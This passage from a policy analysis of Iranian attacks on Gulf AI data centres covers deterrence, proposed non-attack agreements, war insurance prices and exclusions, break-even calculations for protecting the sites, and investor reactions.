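| State | Relations with Israel | Main American air base | Distance from Iran | Ballistic missiles | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, to 4 May | Since 2020 | Al Dhafra | Dubai, 150 km | 549 | 2,260 |
| Qatar, to 30 March | None | Al Udeid | Doha, 250 km | 206 | 93 |
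| Saudi Arabia, to 30 March | None | Prince Sultan | Riyadh, 600 km | At least 52 | At least 1,006 |

The comparison is rough because the Emirati figures cover a longer period and count only interceptions. Distance helps to explain why Saudi Arabia faced fewer ballistic missiles, since many of Iran's shorter-range missiles cannot reach Riyadh. But the UAE intercepted 24 times as many drones as Qatar reported, and distance does not explain that gap because both countries are close to Iran. Both also host a major American base.

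This gap supports Farsakh, but it has other possible causes. The UAE has about seven times Qatar's area and more ports, airports and foreign businesses to attack. Qatar shares a huge gas field with Iran and often mediates for it. Relative to population, Qatar even faced more ballistic missiles than the UAE, with about 66 per million residents compared with 50.

Keeping some distance from Israel did not protect Kuwait, which hosts thousands of American troops. The Egyptian news site El Balad reported that Albudaiwi blamed Iran for a late-November attack on what he called a vital site there, which killed two Italians. Farsakh's article also cites a Goldman Sachs projection that a long conflict could shrink the economies of Kuwait and Qatar by as much as 14%, compared with about 5% for the UAE and 3% for Saudi Arabia. Kuwait and Qatar depend on the Strait of Hormuz whatever their relations with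 Israel.

Oman hosts no large permanent American base and appears to have faced the fewest attacks. This fits the view that bases attract attacks, but Oman's years of mediating between Washington and Tehran may also explain it.

The evidence is much less informative about data centres themselves. Iran fired thousands of weapons at the Gulf, and confirmed drone strikes damaged three Amazon sites, so data centres can explain only a tiny part of how heavily each country was attacked. All three sites were in the UAE and Bahrain, which had ties to Israel but were also the only GCC states where Amazon had cloud regions. Iran listed sites in Qatar among its technology targets, despite Qatar's more cautious diplomacy.

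A Gulf state that turned away American data centres would therefore remain exposed as long as it hosted American bases. One that accepts them adds a new kind of target, and should not rely on their American ownership to deter attacks. Alignment with Washington has, however, brought the UAE easier access to advanced chips since July.

### Threatening a cost in return

Deterrence by punishment works only if the attacker expects to lose more from the punishment than it gains from the attack. Suppose that attacking a data centre is worth *B* to Iran. Let *q* be the chance that its enemies identify it and retaliate, *L*₁ its total losses if they do, and *L*₀ the losses it would suffer anyway. The threat deters Iran if

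*q* × (*L*₁ − *L*₀) > *B*.

The table uses invented values to show how covert methods and existing sanctions weaken the threat. It sets *L*₁ at 100 and gives the value of the formula's left-hand side.

| Kind of attack | Few losses already (*L*₀ = 20) | Heavy losses already (*L*₀ = 70) |
|---|---|---|
| Open missile strike (*q* = 0.9) | 72 | 27 |
| Covert sabotage (*q* = 0.3) | 24 | 9 |

If the attack is worth 30 to Iran, the threat deters only an open strike by a country that still has much to lose. Iran is now under a naval blockade and heavy sanctions, with record inflation and a currency crisis. American and Israeli forces have killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and several senior commanders, but its attacks have continued. Its enemies could still do more damage, for example by bombing power stations, but Iran has threatened to attack Gulf data centres and power plants in return.

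Recent American retaliation has not ended the attacks either. On 17 November the IRGC said it had launched drones at an American radar at Sheikh Isa Air Base in Bahrain. Hours later, American fighters hit an IRGC missile site on Iran's Qeshm Island. Bahrain reported intercepting more Iranian attacks early the next day, according to Gulf News' *Iran attacks Bahrain, Kuwait drone threats keep Gulf on high alert* (2026). An American official justified the strike as a response to aggression against "US personnel and assets". That justification might not cover an attack on a data centre owned by G42 with few Americans on site.

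Identifying who was responsible for a covert attack can take weeks. In July 2022, a destructive cyberattack hit the government services of Albania, a NATO member. Albania took almost eight weeks to publicly blame Iran and break off diplomatic relations. Prime Minister Edi Rama later said the country had considered invoking NATO's Article 5 but chose not to. If Iran shut down the chillers at a data centre in Bahrain or Doha, the response would probably be similarly delayed and might also be only diplomatic.

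Governments can identify an attacker sooner by agreeing in advance how to investigate. The operator would preserve damaged equipment and network records, and allied specialists could join the inquiry within hours. A Gulf state also has to decide how much evidence to publish, since proof of Iranian responsibility may reveal how its intelligence service obtained it.

Threats of retaliation may not deter proxy forces. The Houthis are allied with Iran but have their own reasons for fighting Saudi Arabia. If they hit a Humain site, the Saudis could retaliate against them, but this may not hurt enough because the part of Yemen they control is poor and already damaged by years of war. The Saudis could instead retaliate against Iran, but Iran could deny giving the order, and the strikes could widen the war.

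In mid-November the Saudi-led coalition said it had destroyed 60 Houthi military targets, including missile stores in mountain tunnels. The same day it reported intercepting two cruise missiles and a drone heading for the Riyadh area, according to the pan-Arab newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The raids may have reduced the number of weapons available to the Houthis, but they did not deter further attacks, which continued over the following weeks.

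Saudi Arabia's pact with Pakistan does not solve this. The public statement leaves unclear whether a Houthi attack counts as aggression by a third party and whether Pakistan must respond with force. In *Saudi Arabia and Pakistan's mutual defence pact sets a precedent*, Puri (2025) questioned how robust the pact would be in practice. Pakistan has also mediated between Washington and Tehran during the war, and would find that hard to continue if it fought Iran on Saudi Arabia's behalf.

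Before the war, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that fear of sabotage would deter states from seeking AI dominance. If one state came close to building an AI system that could give it decisive power over the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by spying and cyberattack and if necessary by bombing data centres. Iran's stated motives do not fit this theory. It has accused American companies of helping its enemies and has threatened their investments, but it has not demanded that anyone stop developing a particular AI system. The attacks support the paper's assumption that data centres are vulnerable, but they do not show that sabotage would slow AI development, because the damaged sites were ordinary cloud regions.

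### Diplomacy with Iran

An agreement ending the war would remove the condition Rezaei attached to his threat. The June memorandum shows that the two governments can reach one. *High-wire diplomacy delivered US-Iran deal but hardest stage lies ahead, sources say* (Sayeed, Mills and colleagues, 2026) reports that Pakistani mediators spent weeks on calls and competing drafts before a Qatari push helped to complete the memorandum.

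The memorandum did not protect the Gulf states. In July the six GCC members and Jordan said that Iranian attacks on their territory had "continued uninterrupted" since February, including after the signing on 17 June. This is one side's account, but it suggests that the memorandum left a gap that a future agreement could close. Gulf governments need to help negotiate that agreement, and they need it to include an explicit Iranian promise not to attack their territory.

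By late August Trump had lost interest in reviving the deal on its original terms and preferred economic pressure, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Further talks at the UN in September did not settle the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. Rezaei has since said he did not answer a letter from Vice President JD Vance because Trump had disregarded the June agreement after Vance signed it. Iran's distrust also weakens deterrence, because a threat of more punishment works best when Iran believes that restraint will bring relief, and Rezaei evidently doubts this.

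The GCC combines talks with pressure. Albudaiwi said in Naples in November that its members still favoured de-escalation and mediation (Arab News, *GCC chief calls for stronger Gulf-Mediterranean security cooperation amid regional threats*, 2026). Speaking to the UN Security Council, he also welcomed its Resolution 2817, which demanded an immediate end to Iran's attacks, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The resolution did not stop the attacks, but it gives Gulf governments a legal and diplomatic basis for seeking help.

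A narrower option is a mutual agreement not to attack data centres, even if fighting resumes. India and Pakistan made a similar agreement about their nuclear installations in 1988, and they have exchanged lists of the protected sites every January since 1992, despite several military clashes. A Gulf version could list civilian data centres in Iran and the GCC states, along with the substations and cooling plants that serve them. It would have to exclude sites that do military work and forbid cyberattacks as well as missile strikes. Qatar or Oman could pass on complaints.

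Any agreement with Iran not to attack data centres would have to include the United States, and preferably Israel, because Gulf states cannot promise that their partners will spare Iranian sites. Iran has something to gain, since American and Israeli strikes reportedly hit data centres in Tehran too. But it would give up a threat it considers useful against Washington, and would probably ask for relief from the blockade in return.

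Such promises can also break down quickly. In March 2025 Russia and Ukraine each agreed to a 30-day pause in attacks on energy sites, but soon accused each other of violating it. Nuclear installations have extra protection, because an attack could spread radiation across the attacker's own border. Iran would suffer no comparable harm from wrecking a data hall in Abu Dhabi.

The undertaking would also have to stay in force during a war. A promise that lapsed when fighting resumed would do almost nothing to protect the sites, because that is when Iran has threatened to attack them.

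## Cost, insurance and whether to build in the Gulf

Allies and diplomacy cannot rule out another attack, so the owner of a Gulf data centre has to decide how much to spend on protection and how to pay for any damage. Businesses usually insure against damage, but most policies do not cover war.

### Why ordinary insurance excludes war

An insurer can promise to rebuild one customer's property because it expects few customers to claim in the same year. Suppose it covers 1,000 buildings, each with a 1% chance a year of burning down. It expects ten fires a year, and the chance of more than 20 is below 0.2%. Now suppose the danger is a war that has a 2% chance of breaking out each year and would destroy half the buildings. The average loss is still ten buildings a year, but if war broke out, the insurer would have to pay for 500 at once, which could bankrupt it.

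A single event in a war can also lead to claims on marine, aviation, property and energy insurance in several countries, according to Hammad (2026), *War, Geopolitics And Insurance In The Gulf*. Insurers pass part of their risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure them, but many insurers use the same reinsurers. Reinsurers might also treat attacks across several Gulf countries as a single event, according to an analysis by the broker Howden Re described in Bolivar (2026), *Howden Re analysis points to aggregation risk from multi-country strikes*. Reinsurance often has a limit for each event, so the cover would run out sooner if the attacks counted as one.

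Standard property, cyber and business-interruption policies usually exclude war damage, according to *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in the Hindustan Times. The broker Marsh (2026) explained in a presentation that these policies can still pay for accidental fires and machinery breakdowns during a war, so whether the owner receives anything may depend on the cause of the loss.

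War exclusions complicate insurance claims for covert sabotage. If a chiller fails and nobody can show why, the owner may be able to claim for a breakdown, but proof that Iran was responsible could give the insurer grounds to refuse. An owner without war cover may therefore have a financial reason not to investigate too closely, which would make it harder for a government to identify the attacker.

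In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a standard war exclusion did not apply to the drug company Merck's losses from a state-sponsored cyberattack, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *Middle East conflict could become costliest political violence loss on record*. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at Lloyd's of London, has tried to make such exclusions clearer. A data centre owner should therefore check the wording of its own policy rather than rely on the Merck ruling.

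### What political-violence insurance covers

Owners can buy war cover separately, as political-violence insurance. It covers physical property against war, terrorism, riots and civil unrest, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE, GCC see surge in demand for war-related insurance after regional conflict* (2026). It can also pay for losses during a shutdown and the cost of resuming operations, according to Marsh's *Middle East conflict*. Insurance cannot recover a customer's lost data or shorten a two-year wait for a transformer.

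Terrorism insurance is narrower than political violence insurance. The Fairmont The Palm, a luxury hotel in Dubai that caught fire early in the war, was covered for terrorism and sabotage but had not paid extra for political violence cover, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal. Brokers said many Gulf businesses had dropped war cover in recent years to save money, because they trusted the region's reputation for safety.

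Political risk insurance is a different product, which protects investors against risks such as currency restrictions and changes in regulation. In May the broker WTW expected the price of this insurance in Gulf countries to rise by as much as 20% to 30%, according to Insurance Business' *Geopolitics and digital infrastructure redraw global insurance risk map, WTW says*. The price of war cover for buildings rose by far more.

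### Prices and limits in 2026

Joe Peiser, a senior executive at the insurance broker Aon, said in April that $100 million of war and terrorism cover for a data centre cost $5 million a year, or 5% of the amount insured, up from $250,000, or 0.25%, before the war. He said the most cover a developer could buy for a single property had fallen from $3 billion to about $100 million (Hoffman, 2026, *The cost of 'war insurance' in the Gulf has risen 1,900%*). An analyst at S&P Global Ratings put the price for Gulf real estate at 6% to 8% of a property's value, compared with well under 1% in peacetime (Hindustan Times).

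The limit on cover matters more than the price for an AI campus. A $100 million policy would cover about 0.3% of Stargate UAE's $30 billion cost, and the pre-war maximum would have covered only 10%. Terrorism insurance would not fill the gap. In March Marsh put its usual limit at $1 billion to $4 billion per risk, depending on the location, according to Insurance Business' *Middle East conflict puts terrorism insurance accumulation risk in the spotlight*.

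The insurance market has partly recovered since the first days of the war. By 4 March political risk underwriters had stopped accepting new political-violence risks in key Gulf states (Abbott (2026), *PRI market pauses accepting new Gulf political violence risks*). By 27 March insurers were offering cover again, but in smaller amounts, on tighter terms and at higher prices, according to a WTW executive (Wells (2026), *Continued Middle East conflict drives 'new equilibrium' in terrorism and political violence*).

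In July, many reinsurers were still refusing Middle Eastern risks that involved Western interests or certain kinds of critical infrastructure, according to Howden Re's *Navigating a market in motion*. An American-run data centre could fall into both groups, so it may be harder to insure than an equally valuable warehouse. New insurers were also entering the market, and Peiser's $100 million limit may have risen since April.

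The broker Howden Re estimated that insured losses from the war could exceed $3 billion, about twice what insurers worldwide collect each year in premiums for political violence and terrorism. In September another broker, Marsh Re, put the losses above $2 billion and the premiums at about $2.5 billion. It expected the market's first unprofitable year since the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Middle East Insurance Review's *Middle East losses push WTPV market toward first unprofitable year since 9/11* (2026). The brokers may define the market differently, and both earn money by arranging cover. On either estimate, insurers could not absorb the destruction of a $30 billion campus. At Peiser's April price, insuring all of it would cost $1.5 billion a year, equal to Howden Re's estimate of worldwide premiums.

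Protection can make a site easier to insure. Howden Re says insurers with experience in the region still offer cover selectively, particularly for well-protected property with good data on its risks. Atalan expects the most "insurable" campuses to have an advantage over those that are merely large. Lenders usually require insurance, so a developer that cannot buy enough may have to rely on a government or sovereign fund.

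### Where the 15–20% estimate comes from

In *Emerging risks in the digital infrastructure push*, an opinion column in Arab News, the consultant Lina Tayara writes that capital costs for new Gulf data centres are expected to rise by 15% to 20% because of hardening, anti-drone systems and redundant power. She does not say who expects this, but a few lines later she mentions research by Enki, a commercial intelligence company.

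Enki AI's *Data Center Risk 2026* gives the same range. Erhan Eren, Enki's chief executive, wrote it and presents the range as his own projection, without showing a calculation. He includes higher insurance costs as well as hardening and redundant systems. Insurance is normally a yearly expense, so the estimate mixes running costs with construction costs.

The estimate also depends on what counts as the cost of a data centre. Soliman puts 1 GW of computing at $30 billion to $50 billion, while Alexander's *Gulf States Retain Advantages in the AI Race Despite War* (2026) gives $10 billion to $20 billion or more. The figures may differ because they include different amounts of the computing equipment. A 15% increase would add $1.5 billion to the lowest figure and $7.5 billion to the highest. Eren's range is therefore useful for testing whether expensive protection could pay for itself, but it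 is not a measured cost.

### When protection pays for itself

Take a site worth $30 billion and protection that costs 15% of that, or $4.5 billion. If the protection lasts *T* years and cuts the yearly chance of losing the site by Δ*p*, it pays for itself when

*T* × Δ*p* × *V* = *C*,

where *V* is the loss that it prevents and *C* is its cost. Over ten years, Δ*p* must be 4.5/(10 × 30), or 1.5 percentage points a year. Cutting the yearly chance of total loss from 3% to 1.5% would be enough. If the original chance were only 1%, even perfect protection would not pay for itself by preventing total losses alone.

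An owner who loses a site also loses the income it would have earned. If rebuilding takes two years and the site would have earned $6 billion a year after running costs, the total loss rises to $42 billion and the break-even reduction falls to 1.1 percentage points.

Most attacks would probably destroy only part of a campus. Such damage can last for months, as it has at Amazon's sites in Bahrain and the UAE (Dalatey, 2026, *Amazon's AWS Facilities in Bahrain, UAE Still Not Restored From Iran War*). If a strike did $6 billion of damage by destroying a fifth of the site, protection would have to cut the yearly chance of such a strike by 7.5 percentage points to justify its cost.

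Discounting makes protection harder to justify because the owner pays for it now but avoids losses later. At a discount rate of 8%, saving $1 a year for ten years is worth $6.71 today, not $10. The table replaces *T* with 6.71 to show the effect.

| Loss that protection prevents | Break-even cut in yearly risk, no discounting | Break-even cut, 8% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole site, $30 billion | 1.5 points | 2.2 points |
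| Whole site and two years' income, $42 billion | 1.1 points | 1.6 points |
| A fifth of the site, $6 billion | 7.5 points | 11.2 points |
| A fifth of the site and its income for two years, $8.4 billion | 5.4 points | 8.0 points |

Real protection would reduce the chance of both large and small losses, so its value is the sum of both benefits. If it cut the yearly chance of losing the whole site by 0.5 percentage points and the yearly chance of losing a fifth of it by 5 percentage points, it would save an average of $630 million a year, including lost income. Over ten years, the savings would total $6.3 billion without discounting, well above the $4.5 billion cost of protection. With discounting, they would be worth $4.2 billion, slightly less than the cost.

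These calculations assume that the site keeps its value, but chips become outdated within a few years. If the owner did not replace them and the site's value averaged half its original cost over the decade, the simplest break-even figure would double to 3 points.

The likelihood of war has an even larger effect on whether protection is worth its cost. Suppose there is a 20% chance each year of a war in which Iran attacks data centres, and an unprotected campus has a 15% chance of being destroyed in such a war. The yearly risk of destruction is then 3%, and protection that halves it, a reduction of 1.5 points, just breaks even. If a peace agreement cut the chance of war to 5%, the same protection would reduce the yearly risk by less than 0.4 points and would no longer break even. Nobody can estimate these probabilities well, so owners need to repeat the calculation with a range of values.

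An owner should also judge each measure separately. To break even, a $100 million point-defence system for the same site would need to cut the yearly chance of total loss by only 0.03 percentage points. Cheap measures can therefore pay for themselves even if a $4.5 billion package does not. But each measure can reduce only the risk that remains after the others, so an owner cannot add up the benefits that sellers claim.

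### Who pays

Five groups could pay for protection or repairs, and each arrangement affects how carefully companies build.

| Who pays | How | What this encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Host state | Air defence, or compensation for war damage | Companies may choose exposed sites and spend too little on their own buildings |
| Sovereign fund | Money for construction and protection | Tenants may demand costly protection, or accept a dangerous site because they can leave |
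| Hyperscaler | Its own budget | The company protects its own equipment but may neglect harm to the wider economy |
| Customers | Higher prices, or their own backups abroad | Careful customers spread their data, but others choose the cheapest provider |
| US government | Guarantees or reinsurance | Companies may build where American taxpayers bear the risk |

A data centre is most likely to be under-protected when one party decides how to build it and another bears the losses. Suppose a hyperscaler had to pay the $4.5 billion for protection but bore only a fifth of any loss, because a Gulf fund owned the other four-fifths of the site. The hyperscaler would break even only if protection cut the yearly chance of total loss by 7.5 percentage points, five times the reduction needed if it owned the whole site. It could reasonably refuse protection that would be worthwhile for the two owners together.

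Many Gulf projects have a local owner and an American operator. Soliman argues that partners should include the cost of security from the start instead of treating it as something "that someone else will absorb". A lease can do this by stating what protection each side must provide and how they will divide any losses.

Customers have little control over how a data centre is built, and cloud providers often compensate them for an outage only with credit on future bills. A bank that cannot process payments for several days may therefore lose far more than its provider repays. It can protect itself by keeping a backup copy abroad, but regulators may need to require this, because businesses that ignore the risk can charge less than those that pay for backups until the next attack.

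Some governments already cover losses from war and terrorism. Israel's government compensates property owners for direct war damage from a public fund. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $59 billion in 2024 dollars and revealed the limits of private insurance, according to *How 9/11 changed the insurance sector*, from City St George's. The US Congress responded in 2002 by creating a programme through which the federal government shares insurers' largest losses from terrorism in the country.

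Washington has also used public money to support insurance during the Iran war. On 3 April the US International Development Finance Corporation and the insurer Chubb announced up to $40 billion of total coverage for ships passing through the Strait of Hormuz (Browne Jacobson). A similar scheme for data centres would have to cover buildings that cannot be moved when fighting starts. It would also use American public money to insure sites that Gulf funds largely own, which Congress might not accept.

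If a government offered such a guarantee, making the owner pay the first part of any loss would be a weak incentive to protect the data centre. An owner responsible for the first $3 billion of a $30 billion loss would bear only a tenth of it, so the same $4.5 billion of protection would be worth buying only if it cut the chance of total loss by at least 15 percentage points a year. The government could address this by requiring separate power supplies, shelters and regular inspections as conditions of the guarantee.

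### Winter-Levy's case against building

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, who opposed American AI data centres in the Middle East before the war, makes three objections (EnterpriseAM). He considers the buildings "soft targets" for drones. He argues that protecting them makes the economics of building in the Gulf "much more challenging, or at least more uncertain". He also thinks the United States should not depend on other countries for computing that its economy and national security need.

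The strength of his economic objection depends on how much protection costs. A 1 GW site running all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. Spending $4.5 billion on protection, spread over ten years, adds $450 million a year, or 5.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. American industrial customers paid roughly 8 to 9 cents in 2025, so a Gulf site would need electricity at about 3.5 cents or less to keep any price advantage. If protection cost $300 million instead, it would add only a third of a cent.

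The dependence objection would apply even to a perfectly defended campus, because a host government could still restrict access to it. But the United States is unlikely to depend on the Gulf for most of its computing soon. Alexander cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that American AI capacity would grow from about 15 GW at the start of 2026 to 50 GW by 2028. The UAE's 5 GW campus would equal a tenth of the 2028 figure. Losing it could still hurt a company that had put much of its own capacity there. Gulf governments have less reason to accept the dependence objection because it concerns American interests.

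### Soliman's case for building

Soliman, of the Middle East Institute, argues that the war has not changed the Gulf's main advantages, which are patient state capital, cheap energy and location. In a July 2026 article, *Iranian Attacks Need Not Change the Gulf's AI Ambitions*, Soliman also rejected the belief that nobody knows how to build AI infrastructure in contested territory.

His best argument is that sovereign funds can wait decades for a return and accept losses that would alarm a listed company's shareholders. He points to Taiwan, which built a leading chip industry despite threats from China, and to Ukraine, whose defence industry grew during the war. These examples show that governments can sustain an industry under threat, but attacks on data centres do not create demand for computing in the way that Ukraine's war created demand for weapons.

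Cheap electricity matters less than he suggests. At American prices, the 1 GW site would spend about $750 million a year on power. Its $30 billion construction cost, spread over five years, is $6 billion a year. Even free electricity would save only about an eighth of that yearly amount. Getting enough power quickly may matter more, because a campus full of chips earns nothing while it waits for a grid connection.

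The Gulf's location helps with some services. Soliman estimates that a message takes 25 to 40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to users in South Asia and back, compared with 150 to 200 from the American east coast. The difference could matter for live voice conversations, but hardly for written answers. He compares the Gulf only with more distant sites in America and Europe, and not with data centres in India, which are closer to Indian users.

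Soliman acknowledges that American hyperscalers cannot tolerate long outages as easily as Gulf states can, and that "infrastructure that does not make sense financially will not get built". Attacks on Gulf power stations could also cut off the cheap energy the campuses depend on. He and Winter-Levy therefore disagree partly about whether protection can be cheap enough, and neither has published a calculation for a particular site.

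### Alexander's assessment after the war began

Justin Alexander finished an optimistic paper on Gulf AI for Rice University's Baker Institute in late February, just before the war. He then added a section on attacks, confidence and capital, and still concluded that the region was well placed to become a major AI hub. The working paper has not gone through editorial review.

Alexander expects protection to raise costs, but thinks it may become a normal expense worldwide because terrorists could attack data centres anywhere with simple drones. That would reduce the Gulf's disadvantage, though American sites do not face volleys of Iranian missiles. He favours Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast and considers the planned 1.5 GW data centre at Oxagon, in the kingdom's north-west, the best placed to avoid attacks from Iran or Yemen. However, the Houthis have fired missiles and drones at the Israeli port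 of Eilat, which is even further from Yemen, so Oxagon would be within their range.

Alexander thought investors and skilled migrants could return quickly after a credible peace agreement. Recruiters had already reported a sharp fall in technology job listings and applications, but he thought it was too early to tell whether this would last. His worst case was a conflict in which the United States or Israel bombed Iran periodically to stop it rebuilding its weapons programmes. The repeated strikes and failed negotiations since July look more like this than a credible peace.

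The war's effect on capital varies by country. In March Alexander forecast sizeable budget deficits in Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar, while the UAE might still run a surplus. The Gulf's sovereign funds manage over $5 trillion, so the richest states can keep building even if their budgets weaken. Private lenders may be less willing to finance projects, which would leave Gulf governments with more of the risk.

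### What companies have done since the strikes

In late October, construction was continuing on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf, with no broad stoppages, according to analysts cited by EnterpriseAM. Some work was delayed, partly because of worldwide equipment shortages and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. The investment firm Brookfield confirmed that its Qatar venture would proceed (CSIS).

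A company's decision to finish a data centre is weaker evidence of confidence in the Gulf than a decision to start one, because it may make sense to finish a project that the company would not start today. If it has spent $20 billion on a $30 billion site, it cannot recover that money, so it has to compare only the remaining $10 billion with the value of the finished site.

In September, Microsoft announced plans to invest more than $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030, but only $2 billion of that was new. Amazon's cloud chief, Matt Garman, said in April that he remained "extremely bullish" about the company's partnerships in the region. In October, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Nvidia either declined to comment to EnterpriseAM or did not respond.

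Developers that have not yet committed appear more hesitant. Tahir Gok, an independent consultant on Middle Eastern data centres, told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious about investing further in the region. Joseph Farsakh of CSIS asks how a board could justify a ten-year commitment under the threat of drones and missiles. A sovereign fund can justify one more easily than a private developer because it may value national capacity as well as profit.

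Customers can react faster than builders, since a bank may need only weeks to move its software, while G42 cannot move a half-built campus. Atalan reports that some clients in the Gulf have begun redirecting work to data centres in India, though he expects delay and diversification in the Gulf rather than abandonment. If many customers kept their main services abroad after the fighting ended, Gulf sites could lose income even if they were undamaged.

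Gok warned against blaming the war for every change in investment. Foreign companies were also waiting to see whether Gulf data centres could attract enough customers to justify more building, and that doubt would remain even if Iran withdrew its threats.
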